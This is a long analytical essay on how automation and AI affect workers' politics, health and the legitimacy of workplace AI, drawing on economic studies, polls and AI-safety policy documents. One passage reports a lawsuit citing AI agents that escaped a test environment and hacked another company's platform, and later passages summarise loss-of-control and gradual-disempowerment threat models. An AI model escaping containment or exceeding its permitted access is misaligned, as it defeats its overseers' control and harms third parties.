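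Labourers seem to have rioted less over machines where they had other ways to support themselves. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where people could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them.

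The riots may also have helped bring about institutional reform, according to research that Caprettini and Voth cite. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when they fear revolt. Unrest can be terrible for the people caught up in it and still make a government more accountable, so it would be a mistake to treat stability as good in itself.

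### Robots and elections

Most English labourers in 1830 could not vote. Workers harmed by automation today can express their anger by voting, and researchers have looked for signs of this in places where factories installed many robots.

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) used each area's mix of industries to estimate how far robots had spread there from 2011 to 2015. They compared this with the change in the Republican vote between the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections across 3,108 counties. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots moved 1.3 percentage points further towards Donald Trump than a county at the 25th percentile. The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points after adjusting for population, industry and trade, and comparing only counties in the same state. It is about 0.9 points if exposure is predicted from the industries each area had in 1980, which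 recent local shocks can't have influenced.

Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won if exposure to robots had grown by 95 percent less. The result is fragile because it depends on Pennsylvania, which switches to Clinton by 0.01 percentage points. With the smaller of the two adjusted estimates, only Michigan would have switched, and Trump would still have become president. Frey and colleagues see the vote for Trump as a demand for radical change, but a vote for a major party's candidate isn't in itself a sign of instability.

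Western Europe offers a clearer test, because voters there could choose parties of the radical right. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Robots may already have pushed some voters out of their earlier jobs, so the economists measured exposure by estimating which jobs each voter would probably have held before robots spread. According to Bocconi University, where the economists worked, voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than those at the 25th, a large gap when average support was around 5 percent.

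People more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with democracy. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, found that they felt less able to influence politics too. This is the closest these studies come to measuring the erosion of democratic rules, but it is still indirect, because people can be dissatisfied with democracy for decades without anyone dismantling it.

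### Workers who gained

Automation could make some people angrier but a country calmer overall, if enough others benefit. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022) studied both groups in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*. Using surveys that followed the same British workers over two decades, they tracked how each worker's pay and politics changed as their industry bought more computers, software and communications equipment.

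Every extra £1,000 of equipment per worker raised a graduate's annual take-home pay by about £768 and lowered the pay of someone without qualifications by about £312. Graduates also became about 0.6 percentage points more likely to vote, 0.6 points more likely to support the Conservatives and 1.5 points more likely to support whichever party was in government. Other kinds of investment had no such effects, so graduates weren't simply responding to working in a successful industry.

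This is the most direct evidence that complementarity makes politics more stable. The workers whose work became more valuable because of the equipment moved towards the established parties. These workers, who had at least upper-secondary qualifications, made up 61 percent of the sample in 2015, while the clear losers made up about 20 percent.

But the same equipment made workers without qualifications less satisfied with life relative to others. It also seems to have moved them towards the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party, although the estimate is very imprecise. Technology that complements most workers can therefore strengthen the political centre and still alienate a minority. The Brexit referendum showed that a disaffected minority can win a vote with some allies.

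The study probably understates the harm because its main analysis covers only people who stayed in the same industry. That leaves out people who lost a job and never found another, and young people who couldn't get a first one.

### Health and families

The worst effects of losing a job may never appear in election results. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), the economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter followed men who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the following year, and still 10 to 15 percent higher twenty years later. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in parts of the United States where Chinese imports eliminated men's factory jobs, fewer people married and more children grew up in poor single-parent homes.

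Studies of robots find smaller effects. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* links one more unit of robots in a region to a 0.15 percentage point rise in the share of manufacturing workers with a chronic illness. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* finds that robots had rather small effects on birth rates in six countries. The effects were mostly negative in regions that were heavily industrial or had less educated workers.

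The difference arises partly because the researchers counted different people. Sullivan and von Wachter followed men who had lost their jobs, while the robot studies average over everyone in a region or industry, most of whom kept theirs. Losing a job to a robot may harm a person just as much. If AI displaced a tenth of all workers within a few years, the early deaths alone would be a serious harm, even if nobody rioted and moderate parties won every election.

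### AI and politics so far

AI has had little time to change how people vote, and there is little research on its effects. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". This association was strongest among people who valued their work more for the purpose, company or status it gave them than for its pay. The survey can't establish that fear of AI came first, because pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians.

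Parliaments show little sign of a backlash against AI. Chueri and Törnberg (*Meeting the Coming Wave*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred dealt with AI and work. The radical right mostly joins the mainstream right in presenting AI as an opportunity, while the radical left pushes hardest for restrictions.

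If AI affects voters as robots did, some of the people it harms will support radical-right parties that want companies to adopt it faster. Their votes would then do nothing about the cause of their discontent. These parties could change their position once enough of their voters were losing work.

Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) argues that Americans are anxious about AI but that the real backlash hasn't begun. It guesses that the backlash will begin if unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI. The essay acknowledges that this threshold is arbitrary, but bases it on estimates that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point shift would have been enough to reverse the 2024 election. Voting out a governing party over unemployment is a sign that democracy is functioning, but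 the essay also expects demands that go much further, such as bans on AI in whole industries.

The present calm is weak evidence that societies will stay stable, because few voters have yet lost anything to AI, judging by the Danish and American employment data.

### Would office workers react differently?

Earlier machines mostly hurt people with little education and helped graduates, who then supported the established parties. AI could reverse this, because the occupations most exposed to it include programming and customer service, while cooks and mechanics are hardly exposed. If graduates' pay fell, the group that Gallego and colleagues identify as a stabilising force would shrink.

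Graduates are also more likely to vote, and they tend to live in large cities. Job losses among them could shift many more votes than the number of jobs lost. Free Systems cites the economist George Stigler's observation that recessions shift far more votes than unemployment can directly explain. Later research suggests that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves, so a lawyer who keeps her job may still vote differently after her friends lose theirs.

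Graduates, however, usually have more savings than farm labourers did and more kinds of work to turn to. The availability of other work seems to have reduced the rioting in 1830. Many American graduates in cities also vote Democratic, so they might demand limits on AI or higher taxes on its owners rather than turn to the radical right. Stanig, one of the economists behind the European study, told PsyPost that distress over automation may have taken a right-wing form partly because labour unions had declined. If so, the political effect of losing a job depends on which organisations are there to channel people's anger.

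White-collar workers seem at least as attached to their jobs for non-financial reasons as blue-collar workers are. In Jacobs's survey, 21 percent of white-collar workers said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary, compared with 17 percent of blue-collar workers. Losing status could therefore hurt white-collar workers as much as blue-collar workers.

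Office workers may not be the first to lose their jobs. Free Systems cites an argument by the economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla that jobs combining many tasks are harder to automate completely. A manual job with fewer tasks might disappear sooner, even if AI is worse at each of those tasks today. In that case, AI's political effects could be much more like those of robots.

### Does democracy depend on shared prosperity?

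Acemoglu makes the broadest version of the claim in *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026. He argues that liberal democracy lost support when it stopped delivering the shared prosperity, political voice and public services that had made it popular. The IWB Blog describes his remedy as "working-class liberalism", which would put the concerns of the whole population ahead of those of a narrow elite. The remedy includes pro-worker AI.

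Acemoglu's account is also partly cultural. Automation, offshoring and globalisation reduced the number of good jobs for Americans without degrees. Meanwhile, graduates grew richer and more powerful, moved to different places and lost touch with everyone else's problems. He recalls a meeting of left-leaning foundations about inequality at which speaker after speaker discussed gender, race and sexuality, but nobody mentioned that wages had stagnated or fallen for people who hadn't been to college.

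The British study fits his argument, since workers whose pay rose became more supportive of the established parties. The robot studies suggest that automation has a separate effect. Frey and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they controlled for Chinese imports and offshoring. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots still mattered after they controlled for globalisation, hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status.

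But automation can have a real effect without being the main cause. The average American county moved 5.9 points towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. If we multiply average exposure to robots by Frey and colleagues' two adjusted estimates, robots account for 0.4 to 1.1 points of that. By this calculation, most of the swing had other causes, but the estimate is rough because comparing counties can't detect anything that affected the whole country equally.

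Those causes are also hard to separate. A worker with an insecure job may be quicker to resent immigrants, and Anelli and colleagues found that automation interacts with the other sources of radical-right support. Part of what looks like a cultural reaction might therefore begin with economic insecurity. The reverse is also possible, since people who already distrust the elite may blame it for economic changes they would otherwise have accepted.

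Acemoglu's argument fits Poland less well. Living standards had risen for most Poles for more than two decades before 2015, when voters elected a government that went on to weaken the independence of the courts. They voted it out in 2023. Shared prosperity probably helps a democracy keep its supporters, but it can't guarantee that they will protect its rules.

### Speed or direction?

Caprettini and Voth give three reasons why threshing machines caused more trouble than most later technologies. The machines raised landowners' profits while reducing the share of income that went to labour. They destroyed the main winter work of a very large group of workers within a few years. And they created no skilled jobs, since horses could power them and women and boys could operate them. Telephone operators, by contrast, were a small part of the workforce and lost their jobs gradually.

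When AI replaces jobs slowly, companies dismiss fewer people, because some workers leave each year anyway. Suppose a company employs 1,000 clerks, of whom 40 a year retire or find other work, and AI makes 300 of the positions unnecessary. If this takes ten years, 400 clerks leave in the meantime, so the company dismisses nobody and hires 100 new ones. If it takes two years, only 80 leave, and the company has to dismiss 220.

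Slow replacement also harms people. The company would otherwise have hired 400 clerks over the ten years, so 300 people miss out on a job. Research cited by Gallego and colleagues found that routine jobs in Britain declined largely in this way, through retirement and reduced hiring. The pattern is the same among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI. People who were never hired are less likely to organise a protest than 220 colleagues dismissed together, but they have less reason to feel loyal to the system.

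Even slow displacement can lead to unrest if the gains go to owners for long enough. According to figures cited by Frey and colleagues, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14 percent. Workers attacked machines in Lancashire in 1779, in the Luddite risings of 1811 to 1813 and again in 1830. After 1840, wages grew faster than output.

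Riots, then, seem most likely when machines replace workers quickly and there is little other work. People's attitudes to the political system over decades probably depend more on whether technology makes their work more valuable. Governments therefore have reason both to slow the replacement of workers, which would give people time to adjust, and to steer AI towards complementing workers, so that fewer have to adjust. If a government only slowed replacement, displaced workers would still need other jobs to move into.

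### Can money make up for it?

In western Europe, many voters who lost out to machines moved to the radical right, whose parties often oppose wider benefits, and Jacobs cites research suggesting that welfare payments have not prevented this shift. If people cared only about income, these voters should have supported parties that promise more redistribution, and generous benefits should have prevented the political damage. British workers without qualifications became less supportive of state intervention in the economy as their industries digitised and their wages fell. Gallego and colleagues suspect that these workers feared having to compete with others for scarce benefits.

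Jacobs thinks this is partly because money can't replace what people get from work. About a third of the workers in the survey valued their jobs mainly for a sense of purpose, 23 percent for the company of others and 17 percent for status. Only 26 percent worked mainly for the money. These proportions hardly differed between rich and poor.

The survey also asked how large a guaranteed income people would need to quit their job. One in five would refuse to quit even for 120 percent of their salary. Refusal was somewhat more common among people who worked for a sense of purpose (23 percent) than among those who worked for pay (14 percent).

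The same answers can also be read more optimistically, as a sign that enough money would satisfy most people. Three-quarters of workers would leave their jobs for their full salary or less, and the typical worker would accept around three-quarters of their salary. Andrew Yang's basic income would replace a much smaller part of most people's pay, so if it failed to calm people, that would prove little about compensation in general. But the workers were answering a hypothetical question about choosing to leave, and their answers can't show how they would feel if they were told that a machine does their job better.

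There has been no fair historical test either. England already had poor relief in 1830, but the system was under increasing strain, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to measure how far discontent with it contributed to the riots. Modern welfare states have usually replaced part of a displaced worker's income for a limited time. No country has offered large numbers of workers displaced by machines most of their salary for life.

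Only 2.3 percent of the responses to AI's effects on work proposed by speakers in the 33 parliaments concerned compensation, while 55 percent were for investment and faster adoption. Colantone, another of the economists behind the European study, sees one reason for optimism. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that install robots tend to be successful, and governments could use the wealth they produce to help the people who lose out. With AI, that would require the successful firms to pay tax in the countries where those people live.

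## What makes the use of AI legitimate to the people it affects?

Suppose a company replaces a worker with AI and pays that worker's full salary for life. The worker can still complain that nobody asked them. This complaint is about legitimacy, which has two senses. In the normative sense, a decision is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it. In the sociological sense, which goes back to Max Weber, it is legitimate if the people it affects accept it as rightful. A decision can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Many people once accepted that women couldn't vote, which didn't make it right, and a town may never accept a prison that an elected government was entitled to build there.

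The law mostly lets employers choose their own tools. One defence of this is that workers accept the employer's authority when they take the job and can leave if they dislike it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies that employers govern much of their workers' lives, somewhat like a state but with far less accountability. AI also weakens the defence, because leaving does little to help workers if every other employer is installing the same system.

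### Replacing a workforce or equipping it

Political scientists usually judge legitimacy by three criteria. Fritz Scharpf distinguished two, whether people have a say and whether the results serve them, and Vivien Schmidt added a third, whether the procedure is fair. They were writing about governments, but the same criteria apply to a company.

A hypothetical insurer with 400 claims handlers could let AI settle most claims and dismiss 300 of the handlers, or it could keep all 400 and give them an AI assistant.

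| Source of legitimacy | Replacing the handlers | Equipping the handlers |
|---|---|---|
| A say | They negotiate over timing and payments, or learn of it by email | They help choose and test the assistant, or find it installed one Monday |
| A fair procedure | Notice, clear criteria for who leaves, and a right of appeal | Clear rules on what the assistant records, and a right to challenge its ratings |
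| Good results | Cheaper claims, but most handlers lose unless the insurer compensates them | Better work and perhaps better pay, or simply higher targets |

Only the last row clearly favours equipping people. An insurer that negotiated the job cuts with a union for two years could have a better claim to legitimacy than one that installed an assistant overnight and used it to time every pause its workers took.

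Policyholders are affected too, and they want correct decisions. In the experiments on human-AI teams, people reviewing a better AI's answers often made the results worse, so keeping the handlers could lead to worse decisions for policyholders. Giving workers a veto would block nearly every replacement, since few people vote to abolish their own jobs. Bargaining over the terms is a more reasonable standard, although it does nothing for the young people the insurer would have hired later.

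### The driver's app and the cleaner's assistant

Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Amazon's Flex app for delivery drivers with an AI assistant for cleaners, but both tools monitor workers. The assistant checks each finished job against the contract and sends the cleaner back if something is missing. The economists list cheaper monitoring among the possible benefits to employers.

They still call only the assistant potentially pro-worker, because its designers wanted to support cleaners' autonomy and Amazon apparently wanted central control. But good intentions are a weak guarantee, because a new manager could start counting failed inspections and dismissing the cleaners who had the most. The cleaners would then be in much the same position as the drivers, even though the software hadn't changed.

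A cleaner would be safer with enforceable rights, for example over who sees the images and whether a failed check can count towards dismissal. The economists explain how the assistant helps cleaners but don't mention whether the cleaners helped choose it. People can benefit from a tool they never agreed to, but may reasonably resent it if they can't question its results.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

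Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71 percent expect fewer American jobs over the next twenty years because of AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 percent. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce jobs over the next ten years. People in other countries are also concerned, especially in rich ones, according to a 37-country Pew survey that Lippert (2026) presents in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*.

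People worry less about their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), 27 percent of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In the four countries Jacobs surveyed, 40 percent of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

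People seem to worry more about their jobs once they have used AI. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a survey in which 42 percent of workers who used AI at work expected it to reduce their job opportunities, against 30 percent of those who didn't use it. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, draws on four waves of Gallup data from 2023 to early 2026 and finds that workers who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year.

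Part of the reason may be that people in exposed jobs use AI more, and Makridis finds that workers in those jobs are more afraid. Frequent users may also have a better idea of what AI can do. In either case, AI presumably already helps many of the people who fear it, which counts against the view that helpful tools will win workers over.

Still, these polls mostly measure what people expect, and expecting to lose a job is different from thinking the loss illegitimate. Workers also want some automation. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), workers rated their own tasks. For 46.1 percent of the tasks, they favoured letting an AI agent take over, even after the researchers had asked them to consider job loss and reduced enjoyment. A common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. A nurse might gladly hand over paperwork but object strongly if the hospital automated conversations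 with patients.

Outright refusal is harder to measure. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 29 percent of employees, and 44 percent of the youngest, said they had sabotaged their company's AI strategy. I wouldn't rely on these figures. One of the two firms behind the survey, Writer, sells AI to companies, and the survey counted putting company information into unapproved public AI tools as sabotage. Someone who does that may just prefer another chatbot. A February poll described in *Why are workers resisting AI?* (Sanders, 2026) is more informative. Many non-users said they preferred to work without AI, opposed it on ethical grounds or worried about data privacy.

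### Which jobs should people keep?

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults whether they would support the use of AI in a range of occupations. Participants supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with AI as it is now, and 58 percent when they then imagined AI that did the job better than a person and at lower cost, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

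Much of the opposition to replacing people is therefore about the quality of AI's work. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. People objected to using AI in a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good it was. The public would accept more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' work than AI can yet deliver.

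*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that 94 to 96 percent of respondents supported AI as an aid, although the study's other headline figures count occupations.

The survey collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, according to the abstract quoted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). That is ten occupations per participant and about 25 participants per occupation. The overall pattern is probably sound, but the result for any one occupation is imprecise. Perhaps one of the 25 or so people who judged whether AI should replace cashiers was a cashier, and quite possibly none was. The study measures whether the public would accept a replacement, and the people replaced might answer differently.

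### How politicians have responded

Members of parliament are more positive about AI than the public is. Of the speeches Chueri and Törnberg analysed that took a clear view, 80 to 86 percent of those by right-wing and liberal parties presented AI as an opportunity for work, while about 90 percent of those by the radical left presented it as a threat. Social democrats presented it as an opportunity and as a threat about equally often. Parties in government were more positive than parties in opposition. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 21.8 percent were regulation or restriction and 20.6 percent were training, far behind investment and faster adoption.

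Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of speeches that were about AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18 to 34 percent. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of all speeches.

This gap between parliaments and the public might mean that people have too little say, or that few voters care enough about AI yet. Free Systems cites an American poll from April 2026 in which at most 1 percent of people named AI as the country's most important issue.

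Free Systems also collected the AI bills that American state legislators proposed or passed over three years. Most dealt with immediate problems, especially child safety and schools. The bills about work were modest. Democrats mainly wanted to limit surveillance and automated decisions on matters such as hiring and firing, while Republicans preferred to collect data and plan for changes in the workforce. New York's proposals to tax companies that replace workers go further than most.

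The Democratic bills are relevant to legitimacy because they govern how an employer may use AI on people who keep their jobs. A law that required Amazon to give Flex drivers a hearing with a person before dismissing them would make the dismissal procedure fairer without preventing any automation.

The most drastic challenge so far is a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law. They want to block further development of the most advanced AI, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and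 hacked another company's platform, then turns to cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the case the same way.

The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Their underlying objection is that the companies are exposing the public, without its consent, to a danger that the companies themselves consider serious. Making AI that complements workers would not answer this objection. A company that sold only assistants for nurses and electricians would still impose the risk if it trained the same models to power those assistants. But nobody elected the four nonprofits either, and a halt would also affect people who want the technology.

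### What AI companies say they want

Sam Altman's statement about augmenting people is in tension with OpenAI's goal of building AGI, which the company defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Tadepalli thinks Altman talks about augmentation because it sounds better than admitting to that goal.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other. The AGI definition describes what a system can do, and a company could in principle build such a system and sell it only as an assistant. But customers decide how to use it, and businesses that connect Claude to their own software already use it mostly for automation, by Anthropic's own count. If a system does most of a job better than an employee does, its developer can't promise that the employer will keep the employee.

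The companies' other public statements also suggest that they expect a lot of replacement. Amodei has warned that within five years AI could do away with half of the office jobs in which people start their careers, and that unemployment could reach somewhere between 10 and 20 percent. This is a warning, not an aim, but OpenAI has also proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a robot tax, and Anthropic has floated taxes on computing power and an assistance programme for people displaced by automation. Companies that expected mainly to augment workers would have little reason to suggest these policies.

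I think the companies deserve credit for discussing displacement openly, but doing so makes the slogan about augmentation less believable. Someone deciding whether to accept AI at work would do better to look at what employers buy and how they use it.

### Does complementarity earn acceptance?

Whether AI complements or replaces workers does not seem to settle whether people see it as legitimate. People do seem to accept tools that equip workers, at least in surveys, but Americans would also let sufficiently good AI take over more than half of occupations. Amazon Flex suggests that complementing workers is not always enough either. Its drivers still do the driving, but that alone gives them little reason to regard the way Amazon manages them as legitimate.

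Trust could account for some of the apparent effect of complementarity. Makridis finds that workers who strongly agree that they are respected at work, or that their organisation cares about their wellbeing, are six or seven percentage points less likely to fear losing their job to AI. That is a large difference, since only about 19 percent of all workers think such a loss at least somewhat likely. The link is concentrated among frequent users of AI. It also appears when Makridis follows the same worker over time, so it doesn't simply reflect some workers being more cheerful than others. But workers may also feel less respected because they see layoffs coming.

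Gallup found that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 percent. Overall trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023, but about the same proportion of people thought AI did more harm than good (39 percent, compared with 40 percent in 2023). Trust in businesses therefore can't fully explain why people think AI is harmful.

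The Hollywood screenwriters' contract of 2023 is the best example of how giving workers a say over AI can make a difference. It lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require them to. A studio can therefore breach the contract by requiring a program that writers would be glad to choose themselves. This is only one case, and the writers were unusually well placed to win these terms because they had a strong union and skills that the studios needed.

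People also care about getting a share of the proceeds. Most workers told Jacobs they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income no higher than their salary. If they really would, many would accept replacement on good terms, and the objection to AI would be largely about who keeps the money.

A researcher could separate these explanations by describing the same AI system to workers in sixteen versions, varying whether it replaces or equips people, whether the workers trust the employer, whether they approved the system beforehand, and whether they share in the savings. None of these surveys does this, so the claim that complementarity makes the use of AI legitimate remains untested.

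I suspect complementarity makes the use of AI more legitimate mostly indirectly. When an employer needs its workers, they can refuse a tool they consider unfair, so the employer has a reason to consult them first. Employers who replace people have less reason to consult them, though a law or a strong union could still oblige them to. If that is right, an employer who installs helpful AI without consulting anybody gains much less legitimacy than we would expect from the technology alone.

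### Acceptance that people don't owe

A company might also win acceptance through good public relations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises business leaders to design hybrid systems for morally sensitive work and to take care over "framing AI as augmentation rather than replacement". Makridis recommends that managers connect AI to "team capability rather than headcount efficiency". This is sound advice for a company that plans to keep its staff. If the company plans to cut them, the same words falsely reassure workers who were right to be afraid.

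This is a strong objection to using polls to measure legitimacy. It applies only to the sociological sense, since a campaign that makes a decision popular doesn't thereby justify it. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a useful test, under which people's acceptance of power doesn't count if the power itself produced it. For example, an employee's statement in a company survey that a new system is fair is weak evidence if the employee knows that managers use the system to decide whom to dismiss.

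Opposition to AI can also be mistaken. Nearly four in five Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the payroll data show no general loss so far. If people reject a useful tool because they wrongly believe they will lose their jobs to it, an employer may be justified in using it but still have to earn their acceptance.

Public relations doesn't seem to be working very well. Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 percent in two years, while attitudes toward AI became more negative.

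Free Systems compares AI companies' plans for sharing the wealth to a settlement offer from one side in a negotiation that hasn't started. Americans won the New Deal through strikes and mass movements, and it lasted partly because the people it affected had forced it on the powerful. A bargain that AI companies draft for everybody else could contain excellent policies and still lack that support.

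Free Systems proposes instead that the companies publish data on how customers use AI and where it displaces people, so that those affected can bargain with accurate information. Anthropic's index is a start, but the company chooses what to measure and uses its own model to classify the data. Workers would have better grounds for accepting or disputing such figures if outsiders could check them.

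## Where do these concerns agree with work against catastrophes, and where do they conflict?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they guard against catastrophes such as biological attacks. It doesn't require them to estimate how many people their models will put out of work, or to show how customers use those models. This could be a dangerous gap in the law, or a sensible decision to let others deal with the effects on jobs.

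### Should AI safety include the future of work?

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that AI safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and neglect what may be the greatest immediate risk, that AI disrupts people's agency and dignity at work. Someone who expects a steady career can borrow when young and save in middle age, but this is much harder if AI makes future earnings unpredictable. The paper also raises concerns that students will learn less, that poor countries will depend on foreign AI, and that companies will train models on artists' work without paying for it.

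Freelancers felt some of these effects early. Hazra and colleagues cite a study in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Other studies found that writing jobs on one platform fell by only 2 percent in the first few months, and that demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent elsewhere.

Most of the paper's recommendations are for governments, such as better unemployment insurance, retraining and royalties for training data. It also recommends that AI researchers consider job displacement when they design systems and benchmarks. For example, a benchmark might reward AI for reducing waiting times in emergency departments without measuring the effect on the staff who now make the decisions the AI would make.

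The case for limiting AI safety to catastrophic risks is that they are harder to reverse, larger in scale and more neglected than job losses, and that they need the field's particular expertise. A government can raise benefits after a wave of layoffs, but nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic, which could kill millions. Labour economists, unions and ministries already work on jobs, while few people know how to tell whether an AI system is hiding its goals, and those people have no special insight into unemployment insurance.

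A specialist in neural networks has good reason to work on catastrophes and leave wages to somebody else, because catastrophes are more neglected and better suited to the specialist's skills. That doesn't make wages less important. Replacing people can also do irreversible harm, since some people who lose their jobs die early and a population that loses political power may not regain it.

Hazra and colleagues mainly answer the argument from scale. They cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who argues that smaller harms can accumulate until society collapses, and they add that people are bad at judging long-term catastrophic risks. In the first answer, job losses are a safety issue because they might lead to a catastrophe, so it still relies on the narrower field's standard. The second applies equally to predictions about work thirty years from now.

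There is also a practical reason to treat the two problems differently. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives useful instructions for growing a pathogen, but no similar test can show whether it will displace accountants, because that also depends on employers and customers. Requiring developers to test for job losses in the same way would probably create a lot of paperwork without producing many reliable answers.

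### What official documents include

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the best-known official survey of AI risks, includes labour markets as one of eight risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Labour markets stayed in the report even though its scope was narrowed from the previous year to leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention AI that complements workers as a proposed way to reduce the risk to jobs, but warn that it is often hard to predict which systems will complement workers. They make no policy recommendations.

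The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is narrower. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to consider other risks, and the code's examples include risks to economic security and concentrated power. A company could therefore examine job losses but doesn't have to.

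The term "systemic risk" can mislead readers because its meaning differs between the two documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of spreading AI throughout society, such as unemployment. In EU law it means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, so a company can assess its systemic risks thoroughly without considering effects on jobs.

California's law, SB 53, doesn't cover job losses. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls it "very light-touch". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, says developers must publish safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical incidents. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a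 catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. Putting a million people out of work wouldn't meet that definition, because lost wages aren't damage to property.

So the document that informs governments covers jobs, while the rules for developers mostly don't. This division is reasonable for testing, because developers have much more control over what a model can do than over whom employers dismiss. It makes less sense for gathering information, because only developers know in detail what customers use their models for. A law that can require reports of safety incidents could also require data on use.

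### When does losing work become losing control?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of work is itself a route to existential catastrophe. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems can run without human work. AI could end that dependence in all of them at about the same time. Companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. This could happen without any AI system turning against its owners.

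Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative form, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose a household earns 100 and spends 30 of it on food, housing and energy. If its income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, it is better off, but its share of the economy has fallen by 98 percent. If AI companies meanwhile bid up the price of land and energy so much that the same necessities cost 300, the household can't afford them on an income of 200.

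Kulveit and colleagues consider even the relative form an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use its resources as it chose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting automation as an existential matter only if people permanently lose any realistic means of regaining their influence. The case for complementary AI doesn't require the loss to be permanent, because a generation with no say in how it was governed would be harmed even if its grandchildren recovered their rights.

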